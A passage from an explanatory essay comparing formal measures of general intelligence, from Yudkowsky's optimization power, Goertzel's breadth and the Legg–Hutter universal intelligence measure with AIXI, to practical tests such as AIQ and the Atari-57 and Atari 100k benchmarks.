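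Counting domains above a threshold avoids both problems, but the winner depends on the threshold. B leads at 15 bits, and A leads at 35. A count also ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. Adding the square roots of the scores rewards each further bit a little less than the one before. This still rewards high scores, but it ranks the specialist below both all-rounders. The square root is an arbitrary choice, though. It puts A narrowly ahead of B, and a rule that flattened high scores more would reverse that order.

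*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses a comparison that needs no weights. A system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and others too. The ranking stays the same if a domain is split into parts, as long as each system does equally well on all the parts. But most pairs remain unranked. With a pass mark of 15 bits, B completes everything A does, plus engineering. With a pass mark of 25, A passes only the games and B only engineering, so neither ranks higher. Deep Blue and a tiger would be unranked at almost any pass mark.

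*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the common picture of a single line running from narrow AI through human-level ability to superintelligence. The example of A and B gives that criticism some support, because two agents can have quite different strengths, and their order on the line then depends on how someone chose to combine those strengths into a single score.

### Goertzel's intellectual breadth

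Yudkowsky still has no formula for counting and weighting domains. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that there is no mature formal theory of generality. They call a system more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but say they cannot quantify that range.

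Goertzel did propose a formula. Goertzel wanted a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI, and he restated his measure in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) under the name "intellectual breadth". It takes an agent's achievement in each context, divided by the resources used, and asks how evenly that achievement is spread. A context is a combination of an environment, a goal and a stretch of time. If $s_c$ is the agent's achievement per unit of resources in context $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight of the context, then

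$$p_c = \frac{w_c s_c}{\sum_k w_k s_k}, \qquad \text{breadth} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

The second expression is the entropy of the shares $p_c$. It is zero when all the achievement lies in one context and highest when every context has the same share. If we weight the contexts equally and treat the scores above as achievement per unit of resources, the specialist has a breadth of zero, A has 1.26 bits, and B has 1.56, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three contexts.

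Breadth does not measure strength, and Goertzel describes the two as largely independent. An agent that scores 1 in all three domains has the maximum breadth, 1.58 bits, more than A or B. Improving in one domain can also lower an agent's breadth. If B raised its engineering score from 30 to 100 and kept its other scores, its breadth would fall from 1.56 to 1.15 bits. Breadth can therefore only supplement a measure of strength, and Goertzel gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

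The more serious weakness is again that breadth depends on how finely we divide the contexts. Chess against a different opponent is, strictly, a different environment. If Deep Blue does equally well against a hundred equally weighted opponents, its breadth is $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits, while a person who is equally good at fifty crafts, with one context for each, gets only 5.6. Giving chess a tiny weight does not help, because the formula divides by the agent's own total and the small weight cancels. The measure separates general systems from narrow ones only after we have grouped the contexts sensibly, which is the difficult part.

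### Carrying solutions between domains

A commenter on Yudkowsky's defence of the definition observed that his formula covers "efficient" and "optimization" but not "cross-domain", and suggested measuring how an agent transfers methods between domains instead of counting domains. The agent finds a method that works in domain A, then constructs a mapping from A to B, which may lose most of the detail, to apply the method to a goal in B. The engineer of the honeycomb dam does this by ignoring the wax, honey and bees and building the pattern of hexagonal cells in another material.

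Unlike a list of domains, this approach distinguishes success in several domains from the ability to transfer solutions between them. Natural selection produced both the hive and the dam, so it scores in both domains. But it cannot copy the honeycomb from the bee's genes to the beaver's, and would have to find it again by trial and error. Human engineers can transfer a design between domains, so they get credit for that mapping as well as for the results.

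The commenter was unsure how to turn the idea into a number and suggested measuring the greatest distance between domains that an agent can bridge, the greatest complexity of its mappings, how many mappings it can make, or how fast it makes them. Measuring distance requires a map of the domains, which again raises the question of where one ends and the next begins. Complexity seems a poor measure because some of the most useful mappings are very simple. Counting, for example, works the same way for apples and oranges and applies in nearly every domain. The number of mappings is no better, since anyone can produce endless useless ones. It is reasonable to record speed, since time is a resource, but only for mappings that help.

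The commenter also asked whether being cross-domain might just be efficiency in one particular domain, that of mapping one domain onto another. If so, Yudkowsky's existing measures would apply to it. One could compare how many bits an agent scores in domain B with and without first studying a solution in domain A. If an engineer's dams score 10 bits before she sees a hive and 14 afterwards, she has gained 4 bits from the mapping, and one could compare that gain with the time she took to find it. An engineer who already used honeycomb structures would gain nothing from the hive, however good she was at making such connections, so the test is fair only if the solution in A is equally new to everyone who takes it.

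## AIXI: the Legg–Hutter measure, which leaves resources out

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. This removes the need for a list of domains and settles how to weigh breadth, which Yudkowsky left to judgement. But the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses, and no computer could run the agent that scores highest.

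### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing each action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

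*Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player keeps them by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time, and a player who guesses at random wins a third of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess.

Rewards let a tester set a goal for an agent that may not understand language, as treats let a trainer do with a dog. To test an agent at chess, the tester builds an environment that gives a reward for winning.

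The measure also needs a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up after 640 cycles. Discounting future rewards at a fixed rate would decide between them, but the rate would then become part of the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so the balance between early and late rewards is built into each environment.

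Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\mu$ for an environment and $E$ for the set of all computable environments of this kind. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of its shortest description. The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Each additional bit of description halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the 10-bit one is a board game. (The rules of a real board game would need far more than 10 bits.) One agent is a generalist, and the other is a specialist that plays the board game perfectly.

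| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Small maze | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Board game | 10 bits | about 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Total score** | | | **about 0.119** | **about 0.017** |

The generalist scores about seven times as much. Going from no reward to a perfect result in the board game adds less than 0.001 to an agent's score, the same amount as a gain of 0.008 in the simplest environment.

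Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue. They compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of the reward that followed each action after each observation, and usually repeats the action that earned the most. That learner ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. A learner that remembers two rounds instead of one ranks higher, and so does one that plans two steps ahead. They illustrate the value of planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every round, while climbing gives none but leads to a larger reward on the way down. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two rounds, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will not choose to climb.

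An environment's weight depends on how long a description it needs, which can differ from how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward. No environment is easier, but it gets a tiny weight. They chose complexity to reward Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

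### The agent that scores highest

AIXI is the agent whose policy maximizes this sum:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

AIXI is not told which environment it is in. It gives each possible environment a probability, higher for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities as observations come in. Suppose environment A has a complexity of 3 bits and B has 5, so A starts out four times as likely. If each observation has probability 1 in B and 1/2 in A, the two are equally likely after two observations, and B is eight times as likely after five. At every step, AIXI considers all possible continuations in all the environments consistent with the observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

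AIXI came before the Legg–Hutter measure. Hutter had already defined an ordering of agents to match AIXI's equations, and he and Legg derived the measure from that ordering. AIXI therefore ranks highest because of how they built the measure, so its rank is not independent evidence for the measure.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. Finding an environment's Kolmogorov complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. Even without that obstacle, planning would take far too long. With two actions and four responses possible in each round, the next twenty rounds could go $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, ways, and AIXI has to consider them for every environment.

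Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the problem of AI would not be trivial even with unlimited computation. Perfect chess would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because it is a challenge even to define those problems precisely. He proposed AIXI to define the problem of AI, leaving the computation for later.

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence on the Legg–Hutter measure, but its optimization power per unit of resources is zero, because any finite number of bits divided by unlimited resources is zero. Yudkowsky's fallback of comparing systems at equal resources does not help AIXI either, since with any finite resources it would run out before choosing its first action.

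### Why Legg and Hutter left efficiency out

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence, several of which mention limited resources. They call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent already works under them, and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent.

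Legg and Hutter also say that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They object similarly to W. D. Smith's proposal, which restricts its test to problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They argue that an agent that could sometimes solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent, so the restriction does not belong in the definition.

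*Universal Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to Block's table of conversations. If a machine does well in a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. They still consider efficiency important, but they treat it as a separate quantity, the "efficiency of intelligence", meaning intelligence per unit of computation. They see finding algorithms that score highly on it as a key goal of AI research.

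The first of these arguments is the weakest. All real agents have limits, but not the same ones, and a formula that omits resources cannot show which of two agents uses its resources better. The rat is a better example, because most people would agree about it. But an engineer who heard of such a rat would want to know what its brain design could do at human size. Yudkowsky's definition is meant for that kind of question, while Legg and Hutter's describes what the rat can do now.

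Their measure does count one resource, experience. An agent that needs a thousand rounds to notice that the coins are biased loses more reward than one that needs ten, so fast learners score higher. Legg and Hutter call this "data efficient". Thinking time doesn't affect the score, because the agent and the environment take turns. An agent that thinks for a century before each move gets the same reward as one that makes the same moves immediately.

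### The two definitions side by side

| | Legg and Hutter | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Expected total reward | Improbability of so good an outcome, in bits |
| Goals | Set by the environment | The system's own preference ordering |
| Breadth | All computable environments, simpler ones counting more | Many domains, without a list or weights |
| Resources | Not counted, apart from experience | Divided by, or held equal |
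| Calculation | No program can compute the score exactly | Possible for small formal problems |

Expected reward depends on how much better one outcome is than another, while bits depend only on how few outcomes are at least as good. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent gets twenty yes-or-no choices right and 0.99 otherwise. Getting them all right counts as 20 bits but raises the reward by only 0.01. If another environment gives 1 for a single correct yes-or-no choice and 0 for a wrong one, choosing correctly counts as one bit but gives 0.5 more reward than guessing would on average. Bits are the better guide to how precisely the agent steered, but they leave out how much was at stake, which reward reflects better.

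Yudkowsky rejected average utility because utility has no natural scale. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by rewarding every agent on the same scale, so no agent can raise its score by multiplying its own utilities. The size of the rewards still acts as a second set of weights, because an environment whose rewards never exceed 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence of an equally simple one whose rewards go up to 1.

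Their measure also gives no credit for luck, because it averages over possible outcomes. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them one by one. Saying yes wins each note, but he will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive. Legg and Hutter consider yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Yudkowsky's formula scores the actual outcome, so it would give the survivor a higher score, as it does a lottery winner.

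The source of the goals matters most for a system that doesn't pursue the rewards on offer. Legg and Hutter accept that a system with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. A system could also pursue its own goal very effectively, but it would score badly on their measure if it ignored the tester's rewards. Yudkowsky's measure handles this case, provided that someone can work out the system's goal.

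AIXI does not need outside rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version that maximizes a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, an agent gets a reward only the first time it presses a button, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets none. The Legg–Hutter measure does need a shared set of rewards to rank agents, because if each agent had its own utility function, their scores would have no common scale.

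Legg and Hutter's measure handles resources outside the agent more cleanly than dividing by them does. It scores policies, and it tests them all in the same environments. A crown or a fortune would be part of an environment and available to any agent tested there, so the idiot king and the brilliant peasant would start each test in the same position. Yudkowsky has to correct for the king's advantages afterwards. But the framework treats computing hardware as part of the agent, and it doesn't count resources inside the agent.

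Critics had argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply because they weight environments unequally. They give simpler environments more weight, whereas Yudkowsky relied on the orderliness of the human world. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person would do well in very simple environments, but that much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. They thought a person's universal intelligence might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms, and that only experiments could tell.

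*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* divides the proposal in two.

This 2025 paper supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but it rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. If it is right on both points, there is no agreed way to combine performance across those environments into one measure.

### Choosing the reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, the universal computer whose programs describe the environments. As with program-length baselines, changing the machine shifts a complexity by at most the length of a translator, but here each bit doubles or halves a weight. In the three-environment example, suppose another machine has a built-in instruction for the board game but describes patterns inefficiently. The board game now takes 3 bits, the maze still takes 5 and the pattern takes 10. The specialist's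 score rises to about 0.128 and the generalist's falls to about 0.032, so a shift of seven bits reverses the order and the specialist wins by a factor of four.

Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, the effect can be arbitrarily large, even for AIXI. In their simplest case, the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. They make hell the result of whichever action an AIXI built for an ordinary machine takes first, then choose a new machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On the new scale, that AIXI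 scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

The problem also affects how AIXI behaves. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they can build a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting probabilities that makes AIXI follow that policy. This prior gives most of the probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives it any reward again once it deviates. Suppose the other environments have about 1% of the probability. Deviating can then bring an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

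Experience does not correct this belief. While AIXI obeys, the threatening environment produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary ones, so the evidence never counts against the threat. In sequence prediction, the right answer follows each wrong prediction, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and AIXI may never take the action that would correct it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, a dogmatic AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

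A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, including a very bad one. If it imitates a very bad one, it scores close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it close to the maximum score.

Comparing agents without weighting the environments can work for a short list of tasks, but it fails across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that no agent outranks another if outranking requires doing at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second where they diverge, and another environment does the reverse.

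One remedy would be to insist on a natural reference machine, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of one in 2015. Markus Müller had tried to find the simplest machines by studying how easily machines simulate one another, and proved that his method has no solution. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine does not help much either, and somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. By Leike and Hutter's formula, the machine behind the 1% example needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator has to include a description of the policy, but the description of "do nothing" is very short.

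AIXI's behaviour is easier to repair than the score. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent that the mathematician Tor Lattimore designed to explore more than AIXI does. Its average performance approaches the best possible in the long run, whichever reference machine is used. But it sometimes has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap where no action brings much reward, because its performance is then the best still possible. An agent can also perform well in the long run after a very poor start, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for learning quickly.

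Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Researchers still use it that way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal, quantitative definition of machine intelligence and says the main problem is that neither the score nor AIXI is computable. Yudkowsky's definition also requires a choice like that of the reference machine, since anyone calculating breadth from his 2008 posts would have to choose the weights.

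### Limits on time

In the same article that presented AIXI, Hutter described a computable substitute called AIXI*tl*, where $t$ limits the computing steps per round and $l$ limits the length of a program in bits. AIXI*tl* considers every program within these limits. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get, and AIXI*tl* admits only programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate. In every round, it runs all the admitted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. By Hutter's ordering of agents, AIXI*tl* is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits.

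AIXI*tl* exceeds those limits itself, because its computing time per round is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file, $2^l$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If each program gets a billion steps, a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 trillion years per round. This does not include the computation needed to find the proofs when the agent is built. AIXI*tl* is therefore superior to agents that have a tiny fraction of its resources, a comparison that Yudkowsky's condition of equal resources excludes.

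A different approach is to charge the environments for time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, known as Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\},$$

where $p$ is any program that produces $x$, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. This is the rate of one bit per doubling of running time that can also soften the cutoff in program-length baselines. Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes $2^{60}$ steps, and another has 50 bits and takes $2^{10}$ steps. Kolmogorov complexity favours the first by 30 bits, but the first has a total of 80 by Levin's measure and the second only 60.

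Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. The length of any known program for $x$ plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is an upper bound on Kt. A program $k$ bits shorter than this bound can improve on it only by finishing in fewer than $2^k$ steps, so one can run each shorter program for that long and then stop it. *Universal Intelligence* suggests using Kt or a related proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed prior, in a workable version of the measure. Either would account for the running time of the programs that describe environments, but not the agent's. An agent could still think for a century before each move without losing any reward, so the measure would be easier to calculate but still wouldn't measure the agent's efficiency.

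The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, already used Kt. It asks the examinee to continue letter sequences, much as IQ tests do, and the complexity of each sequence is known. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. Researchers have given the test to people, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable, but they object that the examinee only watches and predicts, and never has to decide what to try.

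### Tests that can be run

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an interactive test that can be stopped at any time. It is meant for any biological or artificial examinee, whatever its intelligence or speed. The environments become harder or easier depending on how well the examinee is doing, and the estimate of its intelligence improves the longer the test runs. Because the test has to produce a score in a limited time, an examinee cannot take unlimited time over each move. Speed therefore affects the score through the time limit, as in Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting facility, rather than through a penalty.

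Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the 2007 formula into a test that they could run on existing learning programs. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Instead of listing environments and calculating their complexities, they generate random programs and treat each one as an environment. A program one bit longer is half as likely to come up, so the weights take care of themselves, and the score is a plain average over $N$ sampled programs:

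$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent earned in one trial with program $p_i$. This method avoids calculating each program's complexity, which can take a great deal of computation. Legg and Veness note that calculating the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs.

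They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded any environment that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a round, which left about 90% of the programs. Half of the environments have their rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested a range of agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled environments. The simplest learner, Freq, tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Three others use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. The most elaborate, MC-AIXI, is a practical approximation to AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. After 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they had expected, with Freq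 just above random and MC-AIXI at the top. With fewer rounds, every agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its complex model was slow to learn.

Legg and Veness then varied two settings of MC-AIXI. Simulating more futures for each decision consistently raised its score. Giving its models a longer memory helped up to about eight steps, after which the scores seemed to level off, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Plotting performance against effort is the test of scalability that one of Yudkowsky's readers had asked for. Yet the main ranking doesn't account for effort. MC-AIXI came first even though it was so much slower than the other agents that Legg and Veness didn't run it on the full 10,000 samples. A measure of efficient optimization would have compared it with Q-learning given the same computing time, or weighed its lead against the extra computing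 time it used.

The results offer some reassurance about the choice of reference machine. Changing the number of symbols, reversing the order of reward and observation, or allowing environments more computing time made no important difference to the ranking, and Legg and Veness point out that BF was the first and only machine they tried. But these were all small changes to one simple language, whereas Leike and Hutter later designed machines to give misleading rankings. The two findings are compatible, because an ordinary machine may give sensible rankings of ordinary agents, but the definition alone does not specify which machines are ordinary. The check is also partly circular, since "sensible" meant agreeing with what the researchers already believed about the agents.

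It is less clear whether a test of this kind ranks humans sensibly. Legg and Veness describe a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the environments caused this result, because rewards moved along random paths, which suits algorithms better than people. That explanation is plausible, but adjusting the environments until humans score higher would abandon the attempt to measure intelligence without reference to humans.

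### Work budgets since 2025

Some recent papers start from the Legg–Hutter formula and add the missing resources. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls the formula practically uncomputable, replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks of known difficulty, and studies how much intelligence a system delivers for the energy it uses. This is close to what Legg and Hutter called the efficiency of intelligence. The paper treats the algorithm and the hardware as one system, because the same algorithm may run more slowly on general-purpose processors than on graphics chips and so achieve less in a given time.

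Computable approximations to AIXI exist, though they are still impractical. *From AGI to ASI* takes them to suggest that universal intelligence is a continuous quantity that rises, in principle, with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. An agent that gets a larger computer and earns more reward has become more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. Yudkowsky's definition counts this as a gain in optimization power, but as a gain in intelligence only if the agent now makes better use of each step.

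AIXI's ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation, but even an environment with a short description may take a great deal of computation to predict, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). The paper therefore defines complexity as the number of bits of additional input a system would need, from its current state, to reach a required level of performance within a given work budget. For example, a system might have to find the only solution to a logical formula with 100 variables. With no time to search, it needs the whole answer, which is 100 bits. If it can check $2^{20}$ assignments, about a million, it needs only 80 bits, because it can try every possibility for the remaining 20. Each doubling of the budget saves one more bit. A system with a better method than trying every assignment would need fewer bits on the same budget, and a system that had already learned the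 answer would need none.

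## Fifty-seven Atari games: breadth over a fixed list

Researchers can't test an agent in every computable environment, so they often use a fixed list of games that run in an emulator. One widely used list is 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home video console. In March 2020 the AI company DeepMind presented Agent57 as the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats three reasons the test platform's designers gave for using these games to assess general competence. The games vary enough to support a claim of generality, and each is interesting enough to represent a situation an agent might meet in practice. Independent companies wrote them for human players, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit their own programs.

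In the blog post accompanying the paper, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) call an agent intelligent if it performs "sufficiently well on a sufficiently wide range of tasks". This resembles the "cross-domain" part of Yudkowsky's definition, but adds the list of domains that he never supplied. Breadth then means the number and variety of domains, from a list fixed in advance, in which a system does well.

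### Scoring against a human tester

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}} \times 100\%.$$

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0%, and one that matches the human tester gets 100%. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human score comes from a person who had two hours to play the game.

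The random player is a baseline, as in Yudkowsky's measure, but the scale measures points, not improbabilities. Games with open-ended scores therefore dominate any average. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, reached 27,469% in Beam Rider. That one game contributed about 482 of the 5,662 percentage points in MuZero's average over 57 games. A perfect run in Skiing is worth only about 108%.

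Puigdomènech and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary agents and twenty tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, for a mean of 240%. Agent B scores 150% on every task. A has the higher mean and median, but B is more general because it beats the human on every task. They therefore look at the 5th percentile, which shows how an agent does on its worst games.

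| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human score | 57 | 51 |

MuZero leads on both averages but learned nothing useful in some games. In Venture it scored 0.4 points, against the tester's 1,187.5.

The number of games above 100% depends on the human baseline, which is not very high. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that some agents average more than 10,000% and are still far behind the human world records. In Skiing, though, the baseline is high, and Agent57 barely passed it, scoring −4,202.6 to the tester's −4,336.9, or 101%. The spread between its training runs was about 608 points. The claim of 57 games out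 of 57 depends on that small margin, though most of the other margins are enormous.

### One recipe and 57 separate players

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using the same learning procedure and settings. In each run, 256 copies of the program played the game at the same time and sent their experience to a shared store, from which a single graphics processor trained the network.

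All earlier programs of this kind had failed at four of the games. Two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, may require hundreds of correct actions before the first reward. Agent57 gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it keeps exploring when the game gives no reward. The other two, Skiing and Solaris, reward the player long after the decisions that mattered. Skiing gives its only reward at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the program has to connect the penalty with a turn it made much earlier.

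A program's discount factor, the number by which it multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, determines how far ahead it looks. With a factor of 0.99, rewards count for little after a few hundred steps, or less than half a minute of play, while with 0.9999 they still matter many minutes later. Looking far ahead helps in Skiing, but learning became unstable when the researchers used a long horizon for every game. Agent57 therefore learns 32 ways of playing at once, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty and how far ahead they look. A controller tries them out and favours those that have recently scored well.

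Agent57 needed far more play than the human tester, who had two hours on each game. It passed the tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames each, or about 2.6 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. In Skiing, it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the program, because the tester already knew what a ladder or a ski slope was. If we count the tester's whole life as preparation, the program's 41 years looks less excessive. But that life prepared the tester for all 57 games and everything else they did, whereas Agent57 started from scratch on each game.

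### What the count of 57 leaves open

Agent57's developers knew every game on the list. They tested design changes on ten "challenging" games from the 57, including the four that had defeated earlier programs, and held out no games to check whether the finished design would work on new ones. Using one group of settings for all the games limited how far they could tailor the program to any one game, but they could still add whatever the hardest games needed.

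The count also doesn't show whether skill in one game helps in another. Someone could store the 57 trained networks together with a small program that recognises which game is running and loads the right one. This package would score 57 out of 57, even though each network is as narrow as Deep Blue. The learning procedure is broad because it can produce players for many different games, much as natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver.

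A 58th game that nobody had considered would instead test transfer, the ability to do well in a domain that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. Agent57's procedure might well learn such a game with enough play, but a score on the original list is only indirect evidence that it would.

A fixed list can even favour a collection of specialists over a more general system. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which handle many kinds of images and text, on 20 Atari games. Trained specialists were available for 16 of those games and came first in 14. For an unfamiliar task, a person would probably still choose one of the general models.

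### Two hours of play

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues named data efficiency as something to improve, and the Atari 100k benchmark already tested it. Atari 100k uses 26 of the games and allows each program 400,000 frames per game, or about 1.85 hours of play. The program chooses an action every four frames, so it makes 100,000 decisions per game.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero outscored the human tester on average under this limit. The paper compares it with DQN, DeepMind's first successful Atari program, on the same 26 games.

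| Program | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | about 2 hours | 190% | 116% |
| DQN | about 39 days | 220% | 96% |

DQN has a higher mean score than EfficientZero, but it had 500 times as much play. EfficientZero scored above the human tester in 14 of the 26 games, a little over half, while Agent57 had done so in all 57 of its games.

Agent57's ranking depends on how much training the comparison allows. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for Agent57 and a newer program, MEME, at several stages of training. In the first twelve games alphabetically, from Alien to Boxing, Agent57 after 90 billion frames beat MEME after 200 million in eight. But when both had one billion frames, MEME was ahead in all twelve, and Agent57 was still below the human tester in nine. Yudkowsky's fallback calls for the second comparison, at equal experience.

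Later programs have improved on EfficientZero. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the best on Atari 100k. Progress has been uneven across games. A method in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) averages 1,204.5 points in Alien after two hours, about 15% on the human scale, and 291.9 in Amidar, about 16%. Agent57 eventually reached about 4,300% in Alien. In Boxing, a program called *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 75 points within the two-hour limit, against the tester's 12.1.

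Atari 100k limits experience but not computation. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that its program needs 17 hours on one graphics card to learn Breakout from the permitted two hours of play, while two rival programs need 27 and 75 hours. EfficientZero V2 also searches through possible futures before each move. A program can therefore do well on this test by using more computation to learn from less experience. That tradeoff is sensible for a robot, which wears out when it practises, but poor for a game that an emulator can easily run thousands of times.

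### Ten mental abilities

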